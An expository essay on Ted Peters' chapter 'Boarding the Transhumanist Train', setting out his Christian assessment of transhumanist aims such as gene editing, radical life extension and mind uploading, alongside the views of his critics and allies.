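# Ted Peters' "Boarding the Transhumanist Train: How Far Should the Christian Ride?"

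## What is Peters' chapter, and what is the transhumanist train?

"Boarding the Transhumanist Train: How Far Should the Christian Ride?" is a ten-page book chapter by Ted Peters, an American Lutheran theologian. It appeared in 2019 in *The Transhumanism Handbook*, a large collection of essays that Newton Lee edited for the academic publisher Springer. Transhumanism (also called H+ or Humanity Plus) is a movement to use technology to overcome basic human limits such as disease, ageing, limited intelligence and death. Peters asks how much of that programme a Christian can support. Asking "how far" allows for answers between yes and no. Someone might welcome a drug that sharpens memory, hesitate over living for several centuries, and refuse to replace their body with a computer.

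Peters is an emeritus professor of systematic theology, which sets out Christian doctrine as a connected whole, at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, California. He co-edits the journal *Theology and Science*, and well before the chapter he had written *Playing God?*, a book on genetics and human freedom. He has also published a spy thriller with a transhumanist plot. Six months after the Handbook came out, in *Ted Peters*, a short profile on a transhumanist website, Peters (2020) called himself "a transhumanist sympathizer who incorporates H+ with a critical eye". He applauded transhumanists for imagining a better future and working towards it. But he thought they were unrealistic to suppose that technology could overcome every human trouble, because human sin might lead people to use the same technology for destruction long before any utopia arrived.

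Peters' views, as described below, come from a longer article of the same year, *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (Peters, 2019), and from his later columns and papers, rather than from the chapter itself.

### A critic in a transhumanist book

The Handbook came out as an e-book in July 2019 and in hardcover that August. It has 66 chapters and 863 pages, on subjects including machine learning, rejuvenation, cryptocurrency, biohacking and art. Lee, the editor, chaired the California Transhumanist Party and advised the United States Transhumanist Party on education and media. In its blurb for Lee (2019), *The Transhumanism Handbook*, Springer advertises advice from "more than 70 transhumanists" and urges humanity to grow up and embrace the movement.

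Peters' chapter is in the eighth and last part of the book, on philosophy and religion. Lee placed it after a chapter by Micah Redding, the founder of the Christian Transhumanist Association, and before one by J. Marshall Strahan on how to think like a Christian about transhumanism. Carmen Fowler LaBerge's primer for Christians opens this run of chapters. Blaire Ostler's chapter on a transhumanist God and Lincoln Cannon's on the future of religion follow Strahan's.

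Several of these neighbouring chapters are by committed members of the movement. In the abstract of *Christian Transhumanism*, Redding (2019) presents the movement as an attempt to reform and renew Christian tradition rather than break with it. In *Transfigurism*, Cannon (2019) invites readers to see religion "through our eyes", meaning those of religious transhumanists. He concedes that most self-described transhumanists are secular, and puts membership in 2017 at a little over 700 for the Mormon association and a little over 400 for the Christian one.

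The blurb's "70 transhumanists" included at least one firm critic besides Peters, LaBerge. In a passage that Peters (2024) quotes at length in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, she holds that the Christian gospel cannot be reconciled with a philosophy of endless evolutionary progress, and she tells Christians to be ready to "expose the sin-side of their plans". Lee, the Handbook's editor, shared the worry, although Peters describes him as a Christian transhumanist. Peters quotes his warning, from the opening chapter, that the biggest existential risk to humanity is humanity itself.

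By contributing to such a book, Peters addresses his criticism to transhumanists rather than to a congregation. He has done this often. The Mormon Transhumanist Association hosted his talk *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, and the talk's introduction credits him with "both appreciation and critique". In *Technological Salvation?*, published in his newsletter, Peters recalls more than a decade of "interacting and partnering with our transhumanist friends" around San Francisco, together with the theologians Arvin Gouw and Brian Patrick Green. The three began by asking whether transhumanism is idolatrous, whether its advocates are naive about human nature, and whether it will end in a train wreck.

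The philosopher Russell Blackford doubted in 2008 that a sympathizer on these terms still counts as a critic. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in reply to an earlier article by Peters, he argued that someone inside the movement could take Peters' general position, so it could not be a critique of the movement. He was a little kinder in his longer reply, *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, published by Metanexus. There he wrote that Peters and others had reminded everyone of some trite truths, and that the reminder might serve as a reality check for any transhumanist who needed one, though it would be condescending to assume that most of them did.

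Blackford has a point about half of Peters' case, since transhumanists can accept that people misuse inventions, and many of them worry about it. The other half is Peters' claim, in the 2019 article, that only divine grace can heal what is wrong with the human will, and a secular transhumanist cannot accept that. His place in the Handbook is therefore about right, because he shares the movement's hopes for a better world and much of its interest in the tools, but disagrees with it about what the tools can ultimately do.

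The choice of venue also fits Peters' view of his work as public theology, which is theology for society at large as well as for the church. He says this theology starts in the church, passes through the criticism of scholars and ends up "meshed within the wider culture", where it should serve the common good. He gives the public theologian two main tasks, clarifying what people are arguing about and helping to build a worldview. Because Peters is writing public theology, his argument has to make sense to readers who don't know the Bible, even though the chapter's title asks about "the Christian".

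### The stops on the line

Peters (2022) gives the fullest version of the train image in an October column, *Religious Transhumanism Resources*. He describes transhumanism as a fast train leaving the station for human enhancement, superintelligence, radical life extension, cybernetic immortality and outer space, with the posthuman as its final destination. In a companion column on Patheos, *H+ 2* (2022), he repeats the chapter's question, "how far should we ride?", for Jews and Muslims as well as Christians. In that column, the public theologian has one foot on the boarding platform and has yet to decide whether to speed the train up, slam on the brakes or switch it to another track.

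Peters counted an evangelical Christian, a Buddhist, a Unitarian Universalist and a Mormon among the believers already buying tickets. A Jewish scholar and a Lutheran refused, because both regard the fragile human body as God's gift. A Roman Catholic and a Methodist were undecided, "still fumbling with their wallets".

**Enhancement** means using technology to raise human capacities above their normal level, rather than to restore health. In the 2019 article, Peters says most people have already reached this stop, because phones and smart watches are now so much a part of their owners that each person is turning into a "digitized extended self". He passes on a forecast that includes camera contact lenses, earbuds that translate any language, suits that add physical strength, brain implants and gene editing. By the definition above, the forecast covers medicine, such as editing out a heritable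 disease, as well as enhancement, such as choosing the embryo most likely to be clever.

**Superintelligence** is intelligence far above the human level. Peters describes two ways of getting there, artificial intelligence and what he calls intelligence amplification (IA), which works on the human brain. His example of IA is an implanted chip that gives its owner immediate access to all of Wikipedia, with daily updates by satellite. He adds that nobody has shown that more information amounts to more intelligence.

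The machine route leads to the Singularity, the predicted point after which self-improving machine intelligence shapes the future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it around 2045. People would build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine would design a still more intelligent one, and so on until machines controlled the further evolution of intelligence and, as Peters puts it, "everything else". In 2019 Peters denied that computers were intelligent at all, partly because none could interpret words whose meaning depends on context. Language models now do this routinely, so his example is outdated. This matters less than it might, because in his main objection to superintelligence he grants its power and asks what people would do with it.

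Peters calls enhanced human intelligence the "front engine pulling the train", and he thinks transhumanists rank it above every other value. *Transhumanism*, an encyclopedia entry by the anthropologist Farman (2022), an outside observer, gives him some support. Farman notes that people usually associate the movement with altered bodies, but locates its core argument in the claim that the mind comes down to information, something more basic than its biochemistry.

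**Radical life extension** means stopping or reversing ageing, so that people live on in their own bodies for centuries or indefinitely. **Cybernetic immortality** means living on without the body. The method Peters takes from Kurzweil is whole brain emulation, which involves scanning all the important details of a brain and recreating them in a sufficiently powerful computer. Transhumanists reason that if a person's memories, skills and personality are patterns of information, then the patterns can run on another material and the person survives the move. The argument depends entirely on that premise, and Farman's account helps explain why transhumanists find it natural to accept.

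Peters lists these as two successive stops, but they look more like alternatives. In *H+ 2* he says that the traveller who reaches the end will enjoy either a greatly lengthened life in the body or a digital life outside it. A Christian could have quite different reasons for declining each.

The next stop is **outer space**, where the passenger may not be a person in any familiar sense. Kurzweil expects self-replicating, non-biological intelligence to fill the solar system and then spread through the rest of the universe, and he regards this growth of intelligence as the purpose of the universe. The transhumanist Natasha Vita-More instead describes a future human who lives much longer than people do now and probably travels beyond Earth's orbit.

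The train's destination is the **posthuman**. The philosopher Max More, whose definition of transhumanism Peters quotes, says that by applying technology to ourselves we can become something "no longer accurately described as human". The "trans" in transhumanism refers to the passage from human to posthuman. More sees human nature as one point on an evolutionary path and thinks we owe it no special loyalty.

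One weakness of the train metaphor is that it implies a single route. Peters assembled that route from several writers, and not all of them want to go to the end. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More admits that it is "a little daring" to write of "the" philosophy of transhumanism, given its many perspectives, though he still finds common themes and values. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey campaigns to end ageing, but Peters reports that he hesitates to accept the name of transhumanist because he aims to improve human beings as they are. That aim does not seem to require the last stop. De Grey's example suggests that a person can want one of the middle stops for its own sake, as the chapter's question presupposes.

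The terminus itself is rather vague until someone attaches numbers to it. For that purpose Peters borrows a list from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, of features that would mark a posthuman condition:

- a population of more than a trillion (the world now holds about eight billion people);
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years, roughly seven times today's worldwide figure;
- a large share of people whose mental abilities lie more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum, which on an ordinary IQ scale would mean thirty points above the cleverest person alive;
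- almost complete control, for most people most of the time, over what their senses take in;
- psychological suffering so reduced that it becomes rare;
- any other change as large or as deep as one of these.

The final item implies that a single change on this scale would be enough, so Bostrom's posthuman condition is a broader idea than More's posthuman being. A trillion people with ordinary bodies and lifespans would satisfy the first marker and still be human. A world in which depression and grief had become rare might satisfy the fifth, also without a change of species.

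Peters describes the train's destination much more starkly. In the same column, he writes that after the Singularity, "Robosapiens will replace Homo sapiens", and he connects the destination with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's phrase about upgrading humans into gods. A Christian deciding whether to ride all the way would first have to find out whether the train is going to a society far larger, longer-lived and happier than the present one, or to a world where Robosapiens have replaced humans.

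## Which enhancements does Peters think a Christian can support?

Peters sorts enhancements by purpose rather than by device, and health comes first. In his column *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* (2023), he promised to cheer transhumanists insofar as they make the world "a healthier place". In *Religious Transhumanism 9* (2023), he added longevity, well-being and flourishing to the benefits for which Christians should thank technology. He also counts relief from hunger, poverty and pollution. Kurzweil hopes nanotechnology, which builds devices at the scale of molecules, will help bring all of these about. In *The Ebullient Transhumanist*, Peters called that vision "noble", though he doubted that sinful people could carry it through without God's help. The broadest purpose he gives is the common good, so an invention that benefits its buyer but harms everyone else would not qualify.

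### Created co-creators and their tools

Peters approves of technology because he accepts the theologian Philip Hefner's description of human beings as **created co-creators**, creatures whom God made to create as well. According to Genesis, God made people in his image, and Peters counts inventiveness as part of that image because the God of the Bible "does new things". He makes this case in *Should CRISPR Scientists Play God?*, an essay in Noreen Herzfeld's collection *Religion and the New Technologies* (2017). There he also takes up Herzfeld's view that the image of God lies in people's relationships with God and one another. Inventors therefore have to consider how their inventions affect other people and the rest of creation.

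The restriction is in the word "created", which James Hughes, a Unitarian Universalist transhumanist, leaves out when he writes that humanity should be "co-Creator of our own future". Peters thinks that thanking God for human creativity counters pride and the temptation to worship what people have made.

He also holds that technology is "only a tool", whose purpose has to come from somewhere else. In the 2024 article, he supports this with Bostrom's remark about superintelligent machines that "we would try to give the AI a goal". Peters infers that however capable machines become, people will still need something like a religious commitment to choose the highest good. As a Christian, he proposes God's promised kingdom as that good.

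The idea that technology is "only a tool" works better for machines than for enhancements. A drug or implant that changes what someone wants also changes the person who is supposed to choose the ends. Peters partly noticed this problem in his 2019 remark about the "digitized extended self", which is hard to reconcile with the tool view.

### Futurum and adventus

Peters considers progress a real good but not the final one. He explains the difference with two Latin terms, defined in the Patheos column *H+ 2*. **Futurum** is the future people build from the past and present, including all technological progress. **Adventus**, literally an arrival, is the future only God can bring, such as the resurrection of the dead and the final renewal of creation.

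Peters thinks that adventus, God's future, already acts while futurum continues. He says it releases people at every moment from "the deterministic grip of past causes" so that they can make something new. Futurum therefore always depends on adventus, which is why Peters can thank God for the work of a laboratory.

The test for a transhumanist goal is whether people could ever reach it with their own knowledge and materials. A cure for Alzheimer's disease and a sharper memory both pass. They belong to futurum, and a Christian may support them if they are also good, safe and fair. Reconciliation with God fails the test because, in Christian teaching, only God can bring it about, and anyone who expects it from a machine is wrongly treating technology as a saviour.

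Whether a goal counts as futurum or adventus can depend on how it is described. Adding two hundred years to a life would be futurum, but a company that sold those years as eternal life would be claiming adventus. Peters advises remembering the difference between "penultimate futurum and ultimate adventus", where penultimate means last but one. On this view, a Christian can work hard for a longer and healthier life without expecting salvation from it.

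The distinction is useful for exposing false hopes, but it doesn't provide a way to rank the goals within futurum. People can build both vaccines and biological weapons, so Peters needs moral criteria to choose between them. He takes most of his criteria from two Catholic thinkers.

### Göcke's proposal and Green's test

Benedikt Paul Göcke, of the Ruhr University in Bochum, published a plea for "moderate transhumanism" in 2017. He thinks it is morally valuable to use applied science to increase people's physical and mental abilities, permanently where possible. The abilities must be good for human beings to have, measured on an objective scale, and no enhancement may conflict with people's character as free and autonomous moral agents.

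Göcke describes such enhancement as quantitative, meaning that it gives people more of something that already belongs to human nature, such as hearing or memory. Replacing human beings with posthumans would go beyond this, and Göcke tells Christians to stop short of it.

In 2024, Peters wrote, "I largely endorse Göcke's proposal." But he objected that it lacked his usual warning about misuse: "We humans break things." Peters agrees with Göcke that free choice should be protected, but he also sees it as the source of the danger. He doesn't turn this objection into a rule, though one could do so by asking what a bad person would gain from each enhancement. A cure for deafness would give such a person very little, while a large increase in intelligence might give them a great deal.

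The theologian Michael Agerbo Mørch also criticizes Göcke, who thinks Christians can accept transhumanist aims partly because those aims, including endless life, are irrelevant to Christian hope. In *Is Moderate Transhumanism Compatible with Christian Faith?*, Mørch (2026) argues that transhumanism always brings its own story of salvation and of the end of history, so its claims are relevant and conflict with the faith. He also accuses Göcke of dualism for separating creation from God's final purpose.

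The charge of dualism weakens Peters' position less, because he believes God's future is already at work in human progress. He has agreed with Mørch on the main point since 2019, when he described transhumanism as a religion in its own right. He can still endorse Göcke because he treats the techniques as separable from the creed. Contributors to a 2025 issue of *Christian Bioethics*, titled *Christianity, Technology, and Culture in the Age of the Posthuman*, make much the same distinction. Several find limited room for enhancement technology in a Christian view of the human being, but all regard the philosophy behind transhumanism as a threat.

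Brian Patrick Green, Peters' co-editor and a Catholic ethicist at Santa Clara University, says Catholics can approve of transhumanists' work and join in insofar as it extends healthy life or enhances human abilities in ways that help people build a better world. That world must let people more fully pursue "truth, beauty, and the common good", and union with God. This condition lets a Catholic support one project and refuse another without judging the whole movement. Green does judge the movement in the title of his essay, where he says "Yes" to technological progress and "No" to transhumanism.

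### One technique, two uses

Gene editing shows how widely these criteria apply. CRISPR is a cheap method of cutting DNA at a chosen place to delete, insert or change a gene. In the CRISPR essay, Peters considers using it against Huntington's disease, which brings dementia, uncontrollable movements and depression. The cause is a mutation on chromosome 4 in which three letters of the genetic code, CAG, repeat again and again. If doctors removed the mutation from eggs or sperm, which is called germline editing, they would spare the child and all later descendants from the disease.

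The edit meets every criterion above. It heals, and people could achieve it for themselves. It doesn't interfere with the child's moral freedom, and probably protects it by preventing dementia. Green's test also supports the edit because it extends healthy life. Peters still answers "Yes, but not yet", because genes work together like the gears of a Swiss watch and nobody knows what removing one would do several generations later.

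Peters therefore applies the Precautionary Principle, a rule from environmental ethics. The version he uses requires those who propose a risky activity to show that it is safe. He thinks this caution should be temporary, while the duty to heal is permanent. He is less worried about editing a patient's body cells, such as blood cells, because the patient's children do not inherit those changes.

Suppose parents want to use the same technique to make a healthy child more intelligent. A single edit would not be enough. Arvin Gouw, a geneticist and theologian, points out that many genes affect complex traits, even height. If geneticists did find a way, Göcke would apparently have to allow it, since intelligence is a valuable human ability and a more intelligent child is no less free. Under Green's test, we could not judge this in advance, because the child might grow up to use the extra intelligence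 for medical research or for fraud.

In *Are We Closer to Free Market Eugenics?* (2019), Peters answers, "Therapy yes. Enhancement, maybe not." He hesitates over enhancement mostly because of fairness. Richer families would buy enhancements first, and over time their enhanced children would form a separate class, the "genrich", above the "genpoor". In *When Do We Edit the Human Genome?* (2019), he repeats the worry about "rich kids" but adds that it is not in itself a reason to slow genetic research.

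An objection about fairness depends on the price, and would be much weaker if a public health service offered the edit to everyone. Peters would then have to rely on his fear that a market in genes turns children into commodities. He responds to that danger with the motto that God loves each of us whatever our genes "and we should do likewise". This is a reason not to choose a child for cleverness, even when the edit is free. But Peters does not make it a prohibition, and at the end of the same essay he looks forward to "perhaps selected enhancements" without saying which.

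He also admits that the line between therapy and enhancement is blurry. Clinicians could relabel an enhancement as therapy to sell it. There is no agreed standard of normality, and the norm would rise once editing became common.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first children with edited genomes, twin girls whose CCR5 gene he had disabled to protect them from HIV. Peters classes this edit as "strictly therapeutic", though it was meant to prevent a disease the girls did not have. Gouw notes that it might also have enhanced their intellects. If it did, the edit was both therapy and enhancement, and we could not have judged it by a rule that permits therapy but forbids enhancement.

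### Is it playing God?

Some critics would reject even the Huntington's edit because they think redesigning human genes is playing God. In Counterbalance's *Are We Asking Our Scientists to Play God?*, Peters observes that people usually use the phrase to inhibit or stop research. He also thinks it raises the serious question of whether humans share some responsibility with God for the world's continuing creation. Because he accepts Hefner's idea of the created co-creator, he must answer yes.

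In the CRISPR essay, Peters separates three meanings of "playing God": uncovering nature's secrets, wielding a doctor's power over life and death, and altering life and steering human evolution. Opponents of gene editing use the phrase in the third sense. Peters argues that their prohibition comes from Greek myth rather than the Bible. Zeus punished Prometheus for stealing fire from the gods, and in *Frankenstein* the punishment comes from nature. But biblical believers hold that nature isn't divine, that God made it, that it is already changing, and that DNA is not the essence of a person. Peters compares editing a gene to cure someone to removing an infected appendix.

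He worries more about Prometheus when he writes about transhumanists. In *Religious Transhumanism 9* he criticises the "Promethean" mood of Simon Young, who proposes in a transhumanist manifesto that human beings replace an absent God. Peters can defend both positions, because a geneticist who treats Huntington's disease need not share Young's ambition. But he is then objecting to an attitude, and two laboratories could make the same edit with opposite attitudes.

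A writer in Christianity Today raises a different objection that does not depend on nature being sacred. The writer argues that God's Word, by becoming human, sanctified humanity "in its finitude and fragility", and that there is goodness in being human and no more. Peters made a similar point in 2019 when he wrote that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is "plenty good enough". But his model of the truly human is the risen Christ, healed of his wounds, so he has less reason to treat present human limits as the standard.

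The Vatican takes a stricter view in its 2004 document *Communion and Stewardship*, which Peters quotes in his 2019 article. He summarises it as teaching that to change our inherited genetic identity is "radically immoral", but the sentence he quotes applies those words only to changing human identity by producing an "infrahuman" being. The document calls it "unthinkable" to use genetic modification to produce a superhuman, or a being with new spiritual faculties, because the human soul is not subject to genetic engineering. It also rules out using a person's biological uniqueness as an instrument for improving some of their characteristics.

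That last step would forbid the edit for intelligence. The quoted passage does not mention curing disease, so it leaves the Huntington's case open. The argument about the soul helps Peters, because if genes do not produce the soul, editing them cannot damage it. The worry about treating a person as an instrument is harder for him to dismiss, since it is close to his own fear that parents will come to see children as commodities.

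### Should a Christian join the movement?

A Christian could accept all the therapies and some of the enhancements without wanting to be called a transhumanist. Micah Redding, whose Christian Transhumanist Association dates from 2014, thinks Christians should accept the name. The Association's members affirm that technology, combined with following Christ, "will empower us to become more human". Peters points out that they did not write "posthuman".

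In an interview for *Religious Transhumanism 4*, Redding agrees with Hefner that technology follows from being made in the image of a Creator. He says Christians have always used technology, from the farming that produces communion bread and wine to hospitals and the printing press. He admires transhumanists because they still take grand hopes for the future seriously. He also sees a practical reason to join early discussions of a technology, because engineers and investors settle much of its future before most people notice, and those who stay out get no say. In *Christ and Transhumanism*, the Christian Transhumanist Association says transhumanism can become a work of love if it is "properly ordered", and presents medical technologies as anticipating the resurrection only in "partial, fallible ways".

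Wesley J. Smith argued in *First Things* in 2022, in an article that Peters quotes, that one can no more be a Christian transhumanist than a Christian Muslim. He says transhumanists are materialists who expect people to achieve immortality for themselves, whereas Christians believe in God and receive eternal life through God's mercy. This description fits many secular transhumanists, but it fits Redding poorly, because Redding believes in God and wants technology to serve God's purposes. Smith's case therefore depends on whether materialism is essential to transhumanism or only common among transhumanists.

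Refusing the label may also protect Christians less than Smith hopes. Jones (2020) explores whether modern medicine already exposes them to transhumanist thinking far more than they realise.

Peters prefers the name "Transhumanist Christianity" to "Christian Transhumanism". He says the noun "bears the weight", and transhumanism's founders were secular and often hostile to religion. Under his preferred name, a theologian would inspect transhumanist ideas like avocados on a supermarket shelf and take only those that served the Christian mission. He first suggested the name in *Religious Transhumanism 9* and developed it in the 2024 article, where he imagines something like a new denomination. It would have to hold firmly to gratitude for human creativity, the use of technology only as a means, and reliance on God's grace because of human sin.

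He isn't wholly consistent about the old name. In the column he writes that Christian transhumanism could not exist "in principle", then decides that the term is not a mistake. In the 2024 article he calls the Association's agenda "a healthy path forward" but allows that its name may strike some people as an oxymoron. The swap does not answer Smith either, since anyone who thinks the creeds are incompatible will object to combining them in either order. It works only if "transhumanist" means just an interest in certain tools and in human transformation, and Redding could probably accept that.

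The new name also changes little in Peters' theology. In 2024 he still applauds the transhumanists' hopes and still denies that technology can heal the human will. But he has changed his position on two points. By endorsing Göcke, he commits himself to supporting a broader range of enhancements than "plenty good enough" suggests. And in 2019 he said that adding religion to transhumanism was like salting the ocean, because the movement was already religious enough, but by 2024 he was proposing a place for transhumanists inside the church.

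## Why does Peters reject technological immortality?

Peters thinks that technology could at most prolong human life, and that a longer life would still need the forgiveness and healing Christians expect from God. In *Radical life extension, cybernetic immortality, and techno-salvation. Really?* (2018), he asks whether to trust "this techno-promise" or God's promise of resurrection. He compares the two promises more fully in *Radical Life Extension?* (2024), a Patheos column in which he invites readers to tick one of four boxes: death as the end of consciousness, radical life extension, cybernetic immortality or resurrection of the body.

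### A thousand years in the same body

Aubrey de Grey wants medicine to prevent the cellular damage that builds up as people age. If it succeeded, people would die only of what kills the young today, such as accidents, suicide and homicide.

The first treatments would not have to be perfect. Suppose a 70-year-old with fifteen years left receives a treatment that adds twenty. If researchers find a better one within those thirty-five years, the patient lives to receive it too. De Grey uses the term "longevity escape velocity" for progress fast enough to keep this going, with treatments adding at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. In 2009 he saw a good chance of defeating ageing within a few decades and forecast an average life expectancy of at least 1,000 years.

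In the 2019 article, Peters accepted that researchers can intervene in the causes of ageing, and he noted that life expectancy had kept rising after demographers expected it to level off. But he distinguishes modest longevity research from radical life extension, and when he asks in the Patheos column whether the radical version is realistic, he answers "Probably not."

Escape velocity is still a forecast in 2026. According to a personal blog post, *The 2026 Horizon of Life Extension and Mind Uploading* (2026), Kurzweil said in a lecture at MIT in October 2025 that science would reach it by 2032. Kris Borer, an investor who also hopes to cure ageing, argued in *Replacement & Biostasis*, an episode of the Free Radicals Podcast, that supplements, lifestyle changes and current anti-ageing drugs add only a little to lifespan at best. He favours replacing tissues and organs, and preserving people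 by freezing.

### A mind in a computer

Kurzweil's hope of uploading rests on patternism, his term for the idea that a person is a pattern of information. Villegas (2023), in *The desire to upload*, explains that Kurzweil holds this view because the body constantly replaces its matter while the pattern continues. If Kurzweil is right, people could keep a backup of themselves and restore it after an accident.

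The roboticist Hans Moravec thinks an uploaded mind might eventually lose every trace of its original body. He admits that such a mind "would be hardly human: it will have become an AI". Kurzweil disagrees, and says "we will remain human but transcend our biological limitations". On Moravec's account, it is doubtful that the person who was scanned has survived.

Copying also poses a problem for patternism. If the scan left the brain unharmed, the patient would still face death, while a second person in the computer would have the same memories. The second person's long life would not obviously help the patient.

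Peters also doubts on scientific grounds that minds can be uploaded. He argues that human intelligence extends through the whole nervous system and depends on the body's interactions with its surroundings. He also cites the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who accused Kurzweil of confusing basic parts of the brain. These objections imply that uploading would be harder, but they don't prove it impossible, since engineers might simulate a body and its surroundings too. Peters himself conceded in 2019 that uploaded minds could keep one another company.

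According to the same blog post, Kurzweil expects full uploading in the 2040s. A much weaker version already exists. Villegas uses the term "weak digital immortality" for something like a chatbot that gives programmed responses and that nobody would think is conscious. Such a chatbot might comfort a grieving family, but the person it imitates is still dead.

### How resurrection differs

Peters' comparison comes down to four differences:

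| | Radical life extension | Cybernetic immortality | Resurrection of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Death** | People postpone it | People try to escape it by leaving the body | People die, and then live again |
| **The body** | People keep their present body | People give up their body | People receive a transformed body |
| **Who brings it about** | Medical researchers | Computer engineers and brain scientists | God alone |
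| **Moral change** | None | None | God frees people from sin |

For the third column, Peters relies on chapter 15 of Paul's first letter to the Corinthians. Paul compares a dead body to a seed, which looks lifeless when planted but grows into something new. The old body is weak and perishable, and the new one, which Paul calls a "spiritual body", is powerful and imperishable. The phrase might suggest a ghost, but Peters insists that the new body is "still a body, only healed".

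Peters holds that the mind dies with the body. He rejects the idea, which he associates with Descartes, that a soul could leave the body and carry on without it. He therefore regards mind uploading as a technical version of that idea, and thinks it has little in common with Christian hope.

A total death raises the copying problem again, because if nothing of a woman survives, the person God raises could be a perfect replacement rather than the same woman. Peters says there is both continuity and discontinuity between the two lives, and he trusts God to supply the continuity. A Christian may find that enough, but a transhumanist could fairly reply that Peters is asking for an assurance about uploading that he can give about resurrection only by faith.

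Terence Nichols, a Catholic theologian whom Peters quotes in the column *H+ 2*, says that eternal life comes "only through and after death". Living longer would therefore not bring a person closer to it. Peters adds that resurrection comes with the renewal of the whole world. Someone who lived for 1,000 years would still be living in the world as it is.

### Two defenders of the body

Jamie Fowler, a Lutheran theologian and laboratory genetics researcher, gives a fuller reason for keeping the body. In an interview with Peters for *Religious Transhumanism 11* (2023), also on Patheos, she starts from the incarnation, the Christian belief that God became human in Jesus. Because God took on a body, she says, salvation includes bodies. Christians also receive grace through physical things, such as the bread of communion. In her view, throwing the body away would mean rejecting God "as both Creator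 and Redeemer".

Fowler also argues that uploading cannot work. According to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, living is itself a process of cognition, even in organisms without nerves. She concludes that nobody can extract a mind from a body, and that a computer would hold only a "shadowy imprint" of someone's thoughts and habits. This argument depends on a theory of what a mind is that Kurzweil would reject. Her religious objection would still apply if uploading worked perfectly.

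Fowler opposes radical life extension because she thinks it is also a rejection of the natural human body, though a lesser one. This is harder to defend, because the patient keeps the body and Fowler herself hopes for a resurrected one "blessedly free from the threats of aging and death". If a body without ageing is good when God gives it, ageing can't be what makes the present body good. She could still object that people are trying to take what only God should give, but that objection is not about the body.

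In Peters' paper, the Jewish scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson rejects transhumanism because she sees the body as God's gift. She also objects that transhumanists plan to make human beings obsolete, as if a flawed species had no right to go on existing. This objection applies to Moravec, who expects the human being to disappear into an AI, but hardly to de Grey, who wants the existing species to stay healthy.

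### More of the same life

Peters' main charge is that transhumanists offer what he calls, in the 2024 article, "an unredeemed immortality". People would carry their selfishness and their broken relationship with God into an endless future, and the cruel would have longer to hurt their victims.

Peters finds the same danger in Genesis. After Adam and Eve eat the forbidden fruit, God sends them out of the garden before they can eat from the Tree of Life and live forever. Peters reads this as mercy, because Adam and Eve would otherwise have lived forever in sin and misery, though many readers take it as a punishment. He concludes that "death is God's gift", because it ends a person's sins and sufferings.

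Like Peters, the Buddhist scholar Neela Bhattacharya Saxena doubts that a longer life would be a better one, but she does not rely on the doctrine of sin. She says cybernetic immortality would offer "only more of the same", a life of craving and frustration even amid plenty.

But the charge is weaker against a long life than against an endless one. Antibiotics also prolong sinners' lives, and Peters thanks God for medicine. A longer life gives a person more time to repent as well as to do harm. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner, whom Peters quotes with approval, says losing one's life for Christ means "a living surrender" rather than physical death. If so, the change can begin before death, and someone aged 900 could still make that surrender.

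Peters could reply that nobody completes the change in this life, however long it lasts. That would explain why technology can't replace resurrection, but it wouldn't show that an extra century of life does harm, because the patient would still die and receive what Peters calls God's gift.

### Göcke's three reasons

Benedikt Göcke, the moderate transhumanist whose proposal Peters largely endorses, denies that an indefinite lifespan would be immortality in the Christian sense. His first reason is that a body that never aged could still die from accident or violence.

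Even if people stopped ageing, they would all die eventually if they ran a constant risk of dying each year. If that risk were 1 in 1,000, roughly the risk for an American in their twenties today, the mean lifespan would be about 1,000 years, the same as de Grey's forecast. The chance of surviving a given number of years would be 0.999 raised to the power of that number. Half of the people would therefore be dead by about 693, only about 37% would pass 1,000, and about one in 22,000 would reach 10,000.

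But if the risk halved every century, then by this calculation about 82% of people would never die. Uploaded people might hope for a similar decline, because they could store backups in many places. Göcke's first reason is therefore weaker against uploading than against life extension.

His second reason, which applies to both, is that by the second law of thermodynamics the universe will eventually reach a state in which life is impossible and no backup could survive. The Islamic scholar Aisha Musa uses the same fact to reconcile radical life extension with the Qur'an's teaching that every soul will taste death, since even people who lived until the end of the universe would die then.

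Göcke's third reason is that what matters to God is the moral quality of a life and the person's response to God's call. A short life can be exemplary and a very long one horrendous, so the length of a life makes no difference to its final destiny.

The first two reasons also count against Peters' own charge. If accidents and physics will end every technologically extended life, technology can prolong sin but cannot make it everlasting. Peters can call transhumanist immortality unredeemed, or agree with Göcke that it isn't immortality, but he can't fully press both objections against the same treatment.

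### Do transhumanists really promise immortality?

Many transhumanists would accept Göcke's first two points. James Hughes says that transhumanists mostly use "immortality" as hyperbole for an indefinite lifespan, and de Grey says that his work would not prevent every death. In 2019 Peters described de Grey as "dedicated to immortality", then quoted his list of the ways people would still die.

Wanting an indefinite lifespan is also different from wanting to live forever. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller points out that someone may not want to die and still not want to live forever. He means this as a criticism of transhumanists, but it also supports those who only want to avoid dying of old age and would leave open how long they live.

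Others promise more than de Grey does. Zoltan Istvan campaigned for president on a platform of immortality, in a bus built to look like a coffin. *There is Mind All Over the Body* (Cohen, 2021) describes the group People Unlimited, whose members consider themselves proof that physical immortality is possible, although their founder has died. Kurzweil, on whom Peters relies most, wrote that "we have the means right now to live long enough to live forever". Peters' criticism is fair to Kurzweil and Istvan, but he should not extend it to de Grey.

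### The treatment and the promise

In *H+ 2*, Peters sums up Göcke's argument as "Not immoral. Irrelevant." If he means it, a Christian has no religious reason to refuse a drug that adds centuries of healthy life. The price might be unfair or the side effects dangerous, but those are ordinary moral questions that any enhancement raises. The Christian would only have to deny that the drug had defeated death.

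There is good evidence that Peters draws the line there. He ends the same column by offering transhumanists "a heartfelt thank you" if they help people flourish in this life. In his newsletter, he says that even H+ can be a tool for Christian ministry, then identifies the promise of everlasting life as part of the transhumanist thesis. His distinction between futurum and adventus places extra centuries of life in the first category and resurrection in the second.

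His four boxes obscure this by making life extension and resurrection look like alternatives. A woman could take de Grey's treatment, die in an accident at 693 and still hope for God to raise her. On Peters' view, she would be wrong only if she expected the treatment to give her the eternal life that only God can give.

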